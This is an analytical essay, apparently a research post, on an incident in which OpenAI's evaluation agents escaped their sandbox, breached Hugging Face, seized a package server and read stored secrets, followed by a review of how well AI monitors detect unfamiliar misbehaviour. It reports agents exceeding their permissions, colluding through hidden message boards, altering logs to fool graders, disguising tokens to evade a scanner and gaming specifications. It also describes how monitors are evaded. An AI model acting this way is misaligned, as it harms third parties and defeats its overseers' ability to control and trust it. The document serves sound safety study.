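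On July 19, the alert came at 12:03 UTC. At 14:43, agents read 956 stored secrets. These included sensor credentials from OpenAI's own security monitoring tool (Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*). Staff began stopping the runs at 17:37. AISI responded faster when agents in its tests went out of bounds later that month, containing the activity within roughly an hour of detecting it, though those agents had not taken over part of AISI's infrastructure (OpenAI, 2026).

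OpenAI didn't yet know that it was responsible for the Hugging Face breach when it asked Hugging Face on July 17, as a customer, whether the breach affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials that its own investigation had turned up. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, describes how OpenAI then learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because of the breach. OpenAI therefore made the connection partly through Hugging Face's investigation.

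### Steps that raised no reported alert

Several of the agents' most serious steps apparently raised no alert at OpenAI. On June 26, agents gained administrator rights over the package server. Staff discovered this nine days later, and only because heavy agent activity had crashed the server.

The gap after July 8 was longer. The next alert OpenAI mentions was on July 19, six days after the Hugging Face intrusion ended. During the gap, agents regained internet access, took control of a machine outside their sandbox, broke into Hugging Face and took over the package server a second time. OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent's attempt to reach the internet on July 9, but the agent found another route. Kaspersky criticized Hugging Face for ignoring blocked attempts, and the same criticism may apply to OpenAI.

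It is unclear whether OpenAI's security tools didn't monitor these activities or monitored them but didn't detect an attack. OpenAI has since begun adding sensors to the machines that host its research workloads and setting a common minimum standard for network and account monitoring, which suggests that gaps in monitoring were at least part of the problem.

### Reading the agents' reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they act or answer. In chain-of-thought monitoring, another model reads these steps, often along with the actions, and flags signs of misbehavior such as deception or attempts to bypass security. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) argues that this can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

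In network records, a request to a package server looks like thousands of others. But during the breach, one agent wrote in its reasoning, "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope." A monitor that read this sentence would not have had to infer from traffic whether the agent's activity was malicious or merely unusual, a distinction Sommer and Paxson described.

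The method depends on models continuing to write down what they intend. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalizing a model for bad thoughts didn't stop most of its misbehavior and taught it to hide its intent. A company that trains a model against its monitor can therefore lose the written evidence of intent that the monitor relies on.

Monitoring also depends on accurate records. Some of the agents tried to alter the records of their own work, mainly to fool the evaluation's automated scorer. OpenAI found that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs shown to its graders and monitors. Greenblatt, who examined the agents' behavior at OpenAI with two staff members of the research nonprofit METR, found that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained successful alterations, all on a small scale. The two findings may concern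 different records. The agents discussed these attempts openly in their reasoning, so a monitor that read the reasoning could have detected them.

No such monitor was running on these evaluations. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the company was already monitoring most of its internal use of coding agents and many of its largest training runs. OpenAI's technical report describes the program as historically focused on internal coding rather than research workloads. Starting with internal coding was reasonable because coding agents work on a company's real systems, whereas a sandbox was supposed to contain the evaluations.

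OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it had a good reason to remove a filter that blocks attacks and would lower the score. A monitor that only reads wouldn't change what the agents do, so the same goal would be a poor reason to leave one out.

When OpenAI reviewed old transcripts after the breach, it found that attempts to probe the surrounding infrastructure had increased during a training run that helped produce the main model involved, as had the more serious forms of unauthorized communication between agents. OpenAI doesn't say whether its monitors covered that run at the time. If they did, they either missed the trend or flagged it without effect, and more coverage would not have helped.

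### What the action reviewer would have flagged

OpenAI ran two of its monitors on the incident afterward. One is auto-review, a part of its coding product Codex in which a model checks actions that need elevated permissions before they run, then blocks risky ones or asks the user to confirm them. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. OpenAI doesn't report how many runs it tested, the exact share of actions flagged, or how many acceptable actions auto-review would also have flagged.

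Whether "most" is enough depends on how a company uses the reviewer. One flag is enough if each flag goes to a person who can stop the run, but if the reviewer only blocks individual actions, the agent can keep trying until one gets through.

A replay of recorded actions can't show what an agent would do after a block. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a scanner blocked another internal model after detecting an access token. The model then disguised the token to evade the scanner, and stated this purpose in its reasoning. The agents behind the breach were similarly persistent, so some might have learned to get around auto-review too.

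OpenAI also reports that the classifiers it uses to stop dangerous cybersecurity requests would have flagged the agents' ExploitGym output as unsafe. This is weak evidence that the classifiers would have detected the breach. ExploitGym tasks require working attacks, so the classifiers should also flag agents that never left their sandbox. If they flag nearly every run, a flag doesn't help identify the runs in which agents did leave.

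### A page more than a day before the breach

OpenAI writes that its currently deployed chain-of-thought monitor would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

The agents first extracted secrets from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 UTC on July 11. Counting back from then, the page would have come before 04:38 on July 10. The agents already had internet access and a new message board by then, but they had not yet found the 14 Hugging Face user credentials they later used. One of them discovered those about five hours later. Stopping the runs when the page came would probably have prevented the breach.

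But the claim is about the monitor OpenAI had in late August, after it had studied the incident. For its review of old transcripts, the company had improved the monitor's recall on the kinds of behavior seen in the incident "using the hindsight of our investigation". OpenAI doesn't say how much of this improvement went into the deployed system, but it would be surprising if none did. If some did, the test has the temporal bias that Pendlebury and colleagues found in malware research, because the monitor is newer than the behavior it was tested on.

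Zaro's tests showed that detectors can do far worse on new attack families than on known ones. A monitor built on a language model that reads text may not lose as much, because Zaro's network classifiers are much simpler. Even so, a monitor's success on a known incident is a poor guide to how it will do on the next one, which may look quite different.

The scale of the incident also made it easier to catch. Greenblatt reports that more than 50 agents found the main message board within a few hours of its first message. Suppose a monitor flags only 5% of such agents, independently of each other. The chance that it flags at least one of 50 is

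1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%.

A monitor that misses 95% of misbehaving agents could therefore still have sent a page in time, even though it would usually miss an agent working alone. The monitor's mistakes are probably correlated across agents, as they are across the steps of a single intrusion, so the true chance of detection would be lower than 92%. Detecting this incident is weak evidence about the monitor's recall on individual agents.

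OpenAI gives no false positive rate for the monitor. The evaluations that began on July 8 launched tens of thousands of agents, according to Greenblatt. If a monitor wrongly paged staff about one in 1,000 harmless agents, a batch of 20,000 harmless agents would produce 20 false pages. That might be tolerable for an on-call security team, unless the team started to assume that ExploitGym alerts were part of the exercise.

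On June 27, two weeks before the breach, OpenAI staff investigated a real alert and found the message board, but they let the run continue. An extra day of warning in July would have helped only if staff had responded differently than they did in June.

OpenAI could run a fairer test with monitors it already had. Earlier in 2026, an internal model built for long tasks broke out of its sandbox to post results on GitHub, and OpenAI paused access to it. The company then built a monitor that follows a whole series of actions instead of judging each one separately. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity.

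That replay has the same weakness as the later one, because OpenAI tested the monitor on the same incidents that had led it to build the monitor. OpenAI had restored access to the model, with the new safeguards, several weeks before July 20. If OpenAI kept a copy of the monitor from before the breach, it could run that copy on the July transcripts. The monitor's builders could not have known about the breach, so the result would be evidence of how well a monitor built from one set of incidents recognizes the next. A full test would also include transcripts of agents that kept to their task, to measure false alarms.

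### How far coverage and escalation explain the failure

OpenAI argues that its monitors work well but were not running where they were needed, and that staff didn't escalate the early signs. The evidence is strongest for the failure to escalate. In late May and on June 27, people at OpenAI saw some of the behavior that later led to the breach, so they didn't need a better detector to notice it. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, also write that the company missed multiple chances from late May on. OpenAI's two accounts, published on the same day, differ slightly on this point. OpenAI concedes in the technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in the shorter summary that they "should have".

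Chain-of-thought monitoring also clearly lacked coverage, since OpenAI admits that nothing was reading the agents' reasoning during these evaluations. This doesn't show whether the monitors OpenAI had at the time would have recognized the behavior. The 11 days without a reported alert also leave open the possibility that OpenAI's ordinary security tools failed to recognize some of the activity.

There is some reason to agree with OpenAI here, because the agents described their intrusion in plain words. A language model can understand a sentence about attacking a third party even if it has never seen a message board in a package server. Recognition could be much harder with agents that write less about their intentions or don't regard their actions as wrong.

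### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. GPT-5.6 Sol was the less active of the two models in the breach. For models in the class of Astra, then OpenAI's next major release, the requirement covers all tool use.

The company also now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding concerning activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If responders can't establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The default on June 27 was the opposite, and the run continued because staff saw no need to stop it. If staff had followed a rule like this from the moment of the July 19 security alert, the runs would have stopped about two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets.

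A pause rule makes false alarms more disruptive, because each one that staff can't explain in time interrupts research. OpenAI is also working on tools that end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers a page. Other changes clarify which behavior staff should escalate, which teams must respond, and who may stop a run or approve restarting it. In September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* added a process for tracking, investigating and disclosing such behavior, along with six reports on cases from the previous six months.

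OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the several layers the monitoring system had by late October. The lowest layer consists of activation probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal states. Above them are a model that reviews activity, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation and then people. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic and has testers try to defeat it. Recorded incidents can show whether the system still catches what OpenAI already knows about. Simulated attacks better show whether it catches unfamiliar behavior, provided their designers don't simply rework the incidents used to build the monitors.

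## AI monitors tested on behavior unlike their training data

A fairer test than OpenAI's replay of the July incident withholds one kind of behavior from everyone who builds the monitor, then measures how much of it the monitor catches. Zaro did this with families of network attacks. Researchers have run similar tests on AI monitors, though more often on single prompts than on long agent runs.

### Probes, text classifiers and prompted monitors

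A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token internally as a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes these activations as input. Its builders run the model on labeled examples and fit the probe's weights to separate harmful examples from harmless ones. A probe adds almost no computation because the model computes the activations anyway, but only someone with access to the model's internals can use one.

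A trained text classifier learns from labeled examples and reads the text itself. It is usually a small, separate model, and it works with any agent whose text it can read.

A prompted monitor is a general-purpose language model with written instructions, for example to rate how suspicious an agent's record looks on a scale from 1 to 10. It may read the agent's actions, its reasoning or both. It needs no labeled examples to get started, but running a second large model on everything an agent does is expensive. Its builders usually try several sets of instructions on known cases and keep the best, so those cases shape the monitor even if nobody trained it for the task.

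### Holding out one dataset at a time

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested probes that detect malicious prompts. Malicious prompts include harmful requests, attempts to talk a model out of its safety training, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in an email, web page or other material that an agent reads. The benchmark has about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets, and 47% are malicious.

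Fomin's main measure is AUC, the area under a curve that plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen malicious prompt gets a higher score s than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half:

AUC = P(s_malicious > s_harmless) + ½ · P(s_malicious = s_harmless).

Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor 1. The ratio of malicious to harmless prompts doesn't affect it.

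Ordinary cross-validation shuffles all the prompts, divides them into five parts, and tests on each part after training on the other four, so every dataset supplies both training and test prompts. Fomin instead trained on all the datasets except one, tested on that one, and repeated this for each dataset. He merged one tiny dataset with a similar larger one, which left 17 to hold out.

| Model whose activations the probe reads | AUC, ordinary cross-validation | AUC, one dataset held out |
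|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin reports gaps of 8.0 to 16.5 points, although the rounded scores for the smallest model imply nearly 17. Even a gap of about eight points can be a large relative change. With Llama, the chance that a harmless prompt outscores a malicious one rose from 0.4% to 8.8%, which is 22 times as high.

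Part of the gap may come from how Fomin combined the results. Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, and AUC can't be calculated without both, so he pooled the scores of 17 separately trained probes. If those probes use somewhat different scales, pooling lowers the AUC even when each probe ranks its own prompts well.

Accuracy at a fixed threshold, which is closer to what a user would experience, also fell. It dropped from 99.5% to 79.4% on a dataset of attempts to get a password out of a model, and from 99.2% to 82.6% on a collection of ordinary emails from the energy company Enron. All the emails are harmless, so the false alarm rate rose from under 1% to about 17%. The probes therefore had trouble with new harmless text as well as new attacks, as Axelsson suspected of intrusion detectors.

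### What the probes had learned

If all the emails in a benchmark are harmless, a probe can do well by learning that anything formatted like an email is harmless. This shortcut fails when someone hides an attack in an email. The datasets were easy to tell apart. A classifier that Fomin trained to identify which dataset a prompt came from was right 96.6% of the time.

To look for shortcuts, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that re-expresses activations as a large number of features, few of them active at once, which ideally correspond to single concepts. Let w_j be the weight a probe gives to feature j when it trains on everything, and w_j^(−i) the weight when dataset i is missing. The feature's retention is

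r_j = min over i of w_j^(−i) / w_j.

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full probe and about 1.9 in most of the probes trained with one dataset left out, but only 0.1 when one specific dataset is left out. Its retention is 0.05, so nearly all of its apparent usefulness came from that dataset.

Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By this standard, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features were shortcuts for Llama and 22 for Gemma. With other cutoffs, the share of shortcuts ranged from 14% to 56%. Eight of Llama's 14 did little more than identify a dataset. The other six are harder to spot because they were more active on malicious prompts, though only as a result of the particular mix of datasets. One kept just 3% of its weight when a single dataset was left out.

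Deleting all 14 of these shortcuts changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carry the same information, so Fomin doesn't claim that the shortcuts caused the gap. When he removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the datasets, accuracy rose by 21 points on one set of attacks, fell by 34 on another, and fell slightly overall. Some of the information that identifies a dataset thus seems to identify attacks too, which would explain why none of the seven standard remedies he tried closed the gap.

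### Gemini's probes and very long prompts

Some shifts between training and test data are easier to repair because their cause is known. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The team trained most of the probes only on short prompts, then tested them on prompts padded with whole code repositories. The harmless padded prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

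The simplest probe gives each token a score and takes the average. With activations x_j for token j, weights w and n tokens, the result is

f = (1/n) · Σ w·x_j.

Suppose each token of a harmful request scores 10 and every other token scores −1. If a 100-token prompt contains 50 harmful tokens, the average is 4.5 and the probe flags it. If the same 50 tokens sit in a prompt of 900,000, the average is about −1 and the request gets through. Using the highest token score instead of the average avoids this dilution, but each additional harmless token then adds another chance of a false alarm.

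Kramár and colleagues prefer a probe that takes a weighted average over every stretch of ten neighboring tokens, using learned weights, and then uses the highest of these averages. One odd token is less likely to trigger it, and padding can't dilute a short harmful passage. The table compares this probe with some other monitors. An attention probe averages over the whole prompt but gives some tokens more weight than others.

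| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Probe, highest ten-token average | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Probe, sum of 20 highest-token scores | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
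| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% |

Training on long prompts fixed the problem but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The new design did nearly as well without any long training prompts. However, its designers knew it had to handle long prompts, so their success shows that engineers can fix a known weakness. It is less reassuring about weaknesses nobody has found.

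The preferred probe missed 26% of attacks that emerged gradually over a conversation, even though its training data included such conversations. It had not trained on attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, and it missed 42% of those. Prompted Flash missed 14% of the gradual attacks and 21% of the rewritten ones. But Flash also wrongly flagged 14% of short, harmless questions about security, twice the probe's rate, so its lower miss rates may be partly due to flagging more inputs overall.

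The probe and Flash together made fewer weighted errors than either did alone, though the margins of error are wide. In this setup, the probe passed only its uncertain cases, about 8% of prompts, to Flash. But Flash never receives an attack that the probe confidently scores as harmless. The layered system that OpenAI described in October, which has probes at the bottom, could miss attacks in the same way if its upper layers examine only what the probes flag.

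### Training on known misbehavior

Trained text classifiers also had trouble with unfamiliar attacks. Fomin tested LlamaGuard, which Meta trained to recognize harmful requests. It caught 97% of those requests but only 27% of prompt injections hidden in outside material, while flagging 3% of harmless prompts. At a similar false positive rate, his own probe caught 53% of the hidden injections without training on the dataset they came from.

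Two classifiers built to detect prompt injection did no better. One caught 8% of the hidden injections. The other caught almost every attack but also flagged 82% of harmless prompts.

Comparing these products can't show the effect of their training data, because they differ in many other ways. A better test is to train one model on different examples. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on up to 153,581 examples to test whether training on misbehavior that is easy to collect, such as insecure code, helps a monitor recognize subtler kinds. The hardest kind was specification gaming, in which a model appears to complete a task by exploiting a loophole, for instance by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem.

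Training a monitor on insecure code cut the share of insecure code cases it missed from 59% to zero, with false alarms on only 3% of harmless cases. But the same monitor missed 86% of specification gaming in coding tasks. A monitor trained on the full dataset still missed 70% of specification gaming, compared with 49% before any training.

Some of that increase may come from the monitor flagging less overall rather than from a loss of ability, since the full training also reduced its false alarms. Yang and colleagues' monitors answer only yes or no, so they have no threshold that could be adjusted to compare them at the same false alarm rate. Training on examples of models swayed by a user's hints instead made the monitor flag more. It caught nearly everything but wrongly flagged 64% to 93% of harmless cases. Neither monitor would be much use against misbehavior it hadn't trained on. A model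 twice the size showed the same pattern.

### Prompted monitors in new environments

Prompted monitors rely on written instructions instead of training on labeled cases, so the relevant test is whether instructions chosen on one set of cases also work on another. Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, tested this for scheming, in which an agent secretly pursues a goal its operators don't want. Real examples are rare, so they had language models generate 2,000 synthetic records of agents at work, half of which included scheming. They tried 15 sets of instructions with three different models as the monitor and kept the combinations that did best on these records.

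The test used 7,500 runs in which agents worked with real code and tools in five environments. In half of them, the agent had secret instructions to do something clearly harmful, such as forwarding private emails or adding a backdoor. The monitors had access only to the agents' actions and messages to users, not to their reasoning.

Storf and colleagues measured average recall over all false positive rates from 0 to 20%:

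(1 / 0.2) · ∫ recall d(false positive rate), from 0 to 0.2.

The best monitors scored 0.85 and 0.87 on this measure, where guessing scores 0.10, so instructions chosen using only artificial records worked fairly well on real software. Further tuning on those records mostly didn't help, and sometimes made the monitors worse in the new environments.

Surprisingly, choosing the instructions on 1,000 runs from some of the test environments gave a score of only 0.81. If unfamiliar environments were the main problem, choosing the instructions there should have helped. Storf and colleagues tried this only to a limited extent, but the result suggests that most of the remaining errors have another cause. Common errors included accepting an agent's plausible technical excuse for a harmful action and overlooking a suspicious action because the agent had openly mentioned it and made it sound harmless.

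These results are probably better than a company would get. Storf and colleagues excluded runs in which an agent tried to carry out its secret task and failed, which made up about half of all runs with a secret task. The measure also includes recall at false positive rates of 10% or 20%, which would produce too many alerts for any team to review.

Prompted monitors also vary widely in how much misbehavior they miss, from under 10% to about 70% among the 22 models that Yang and colleagues tested with prompts alone. In Fomin's tests, the same small model caught from 11% to 93% of hidden prompt injections, depending on which of four wordings its instructions used. The wording that caught 93% also flagged 19% of harmless prompts overall, including 91% of the harmless emails in one dataset.

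### Monitors on coding agents at work

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a prompted monitor that checks the riskier actions of the company's coding agent before they run. The monitor reads the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the monitor to approve an action.

On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, the monitor wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to outsiders, and 17% (about nine) of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had allowed. With so few real cases, the true miss rate for such actions could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%, even if the 52 were a random sample. Anthropic also used these 52 cases to tune the monitor's first stage, so the monitor may do worse on new ones.

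In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor recognized that the action was dangerous but wrongly decided that the user had agreed to it. In one example, the user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the monitor treated this as permission to overwrite the project's recorded history. A person might make the same mistake, and it has little to do with whether the action was familiar.

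A later test used attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic improved the monitor, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the new version caught about half of the held-out attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across the shared and held-out attacks combined, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. This is good evidence that the monitor improved on more than the attacks Anthropic had studied, but Anthropic doesn't report whether false alarms increased.

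Anthropic also compared the monitor with the people it replaces, in an experiment where 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests for approval. The testers stopped the command 13.6% of the time, while the monitor stopped 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than most users. Even so, an imperfect monitor may be much better than a user who approves everything out of habit.

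Anthropic also commissioned a test of how well coding agents resist prompt injections, using 72 scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen. Attacks on an OpenAI model succeeded 19% of the time without a monitor and 5.8% of the time with auto-review, the action checker in OpenAI's Codex. Auto-review seems to have stopped about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, although OpenAI has since released a new version. No attacks succeeded with Claude's own monitor, but almost none succeeded without it, so the test provides little evidence of how well the monitor works.

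New agents can cause security problems even when nobody attacks them. OpenAI's earlier models usually gave up when they ran into the limits of their sandbox. The model it built for long tasks spent an hour looking for a flaw, then broke out to post results on GitHub. OpenAI writes that its tests before deployment hadn't captured failures of this kind.

The monitor that OpenAI then built to follow whole runs can pause the session and ask the user to review it. The actions it missed in the replay of earlier incidents included a command that would have stopped every process the agent had permission to stop on one machine. OpenAI rated this miss as low-severity, but the command had no effect only because it timed out, so the rating may make the monitor look better than it is.

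OpenAI made the first version of this monitor deliberately cautious and has since been trying to reduce unnecessary interruptions. OpenAI saw no serious evasion of the safeguards in the first few weeks after restoring access, but it relies partly on the monitor to detect evasion. The July account doesn't give the number of sessions monitored, the number of alerts or the share of alerts that were false, so outsiders can't judge whether the monitor catches more because it recognizes misbehavior better or because it interrupts more often.

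### Reasons to expect the same weakness

AI monitors may fail like older detectors, partly because their builders have few real cases to learn from. Anthropic had 52, and Storf and colleagues had to invent theirs. Storf and colleagues' results show that artificial cases can help, but these may also be too easy to detect. Anthropic's monitor missed real cases at three times the rate it missed artificial ones, although the two sets contained different kinds of misbehavior.

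Builders also tune their monitors on the cases they know, so the monitors may miss unfamiliar behavior. The results for trained monitors strongly support this concern, since Fomin's probes lost accuracy on new datasets and Yang and colleagues' fine-tuned models missed most specification gaming. The evidence is weaker for prompted monitors, which heavy tuning sometimes hurt, but which still worked well on new cases when tuned lightly by choosing among instructions.

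Like any other detector, an AI monitor can raise mostly false alarms when dangerous actions are rare. Suppose an agent takes a million actions and 100 of them are dangerous. A monitor with Anthropic's reported error rates would block 83 of those and about 4,000 harmless ones, so only 2% of the blocked actions would be dangerous. That would be intolerable if an analyst had to investigate each one. False alarms do much less harm when the agent can respond to them itself, as in Claude Code, where it usually just tries another way and the system turns to the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

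The agents keep changing. OpenAI's persistent model did things its predecessors hadn't, much as new malware families do. A probe's weights are also fitted to one model's activations, so its builders have to refit it for the next model. Even then, the same method can give very different results on different models. Without training on a dataset of attacks delivered through an agent's tools, Fomin's probe caught 98.9% of those attacks with Llama and none with the smallest Qwen model.

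### Reasons to expect something better

The main counterargument is that a language model can recognize what an agent is trying to do even when the method is new. This is easy when the agent writes down its plan to attack a third party, as one did in July. Prompted Gemini Flash also handled very long prompts without special training, while the simpler probes failed almost completely. But Flash Lite, a cheaper model, missed more than half of the same attacks, so this advantage depends on using a capable model.

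Plain language can also mislead a monitor. Storf and colleagues' monitors accepted harmless-sounding explanations, and Anthropic found that its monitor did worse on the real cases when it could also read the agent's messages and tool outputs. An agent's private reasoning may be more candid than its messages to a user, but a monitor still has to judge whether it is reliable.

Another argument is that engineers can give a prompted monitor new instructions in minutes, whereas a classifier needs new labels and retraining. The test with Apollo Research supports this, since the improved monitor caught attacks that Anthropic hadn't seen. But when Anthropic tried to fix the mistakes about consent by rewording the instructions, every version it tried did more harm than good. Fomin's four wordings mostly exchanged missed attacks for false alarms, which an engineer can do with any detector by moving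 the threshold.

Someone also has to discover a new kind of misbehavior before writing an instruction about it. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, proposes using a reasoning model to infer from users' replies whether something went wrong. This doesn't require a predefined list of misbehavior, but it does require a user who notices the problem and reacts to it, so it is better suited to conversations than to agents that work unattended for days.

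The last argument is that the company running an agent controls the records. A hacked company sees only the traces an intruder leaves, while the agent's operator can log every instruction and action and add whatever context the monitor lacks. Anthropic's improvements show how useful added context can be. Sending code to a repository may be routine if the repository is private and a serious leak if it is public, and a monitor couldn't tell which from the command alone, however many past leaks it had learned from.

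An operator can also record activations, which no outside detector can see. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal when models cheat to earn a reward, and probes that detect it. Goodfire sells tools for examining models, so it has an interest in the result. If the signal is the same whatever the task, a probe could detect cheating on kinds of tasks absent from its training data. Testing this requires holding out whole kinds of tasks from training. Fomin's probes also looked nearly perfect until he held out whole datasets.
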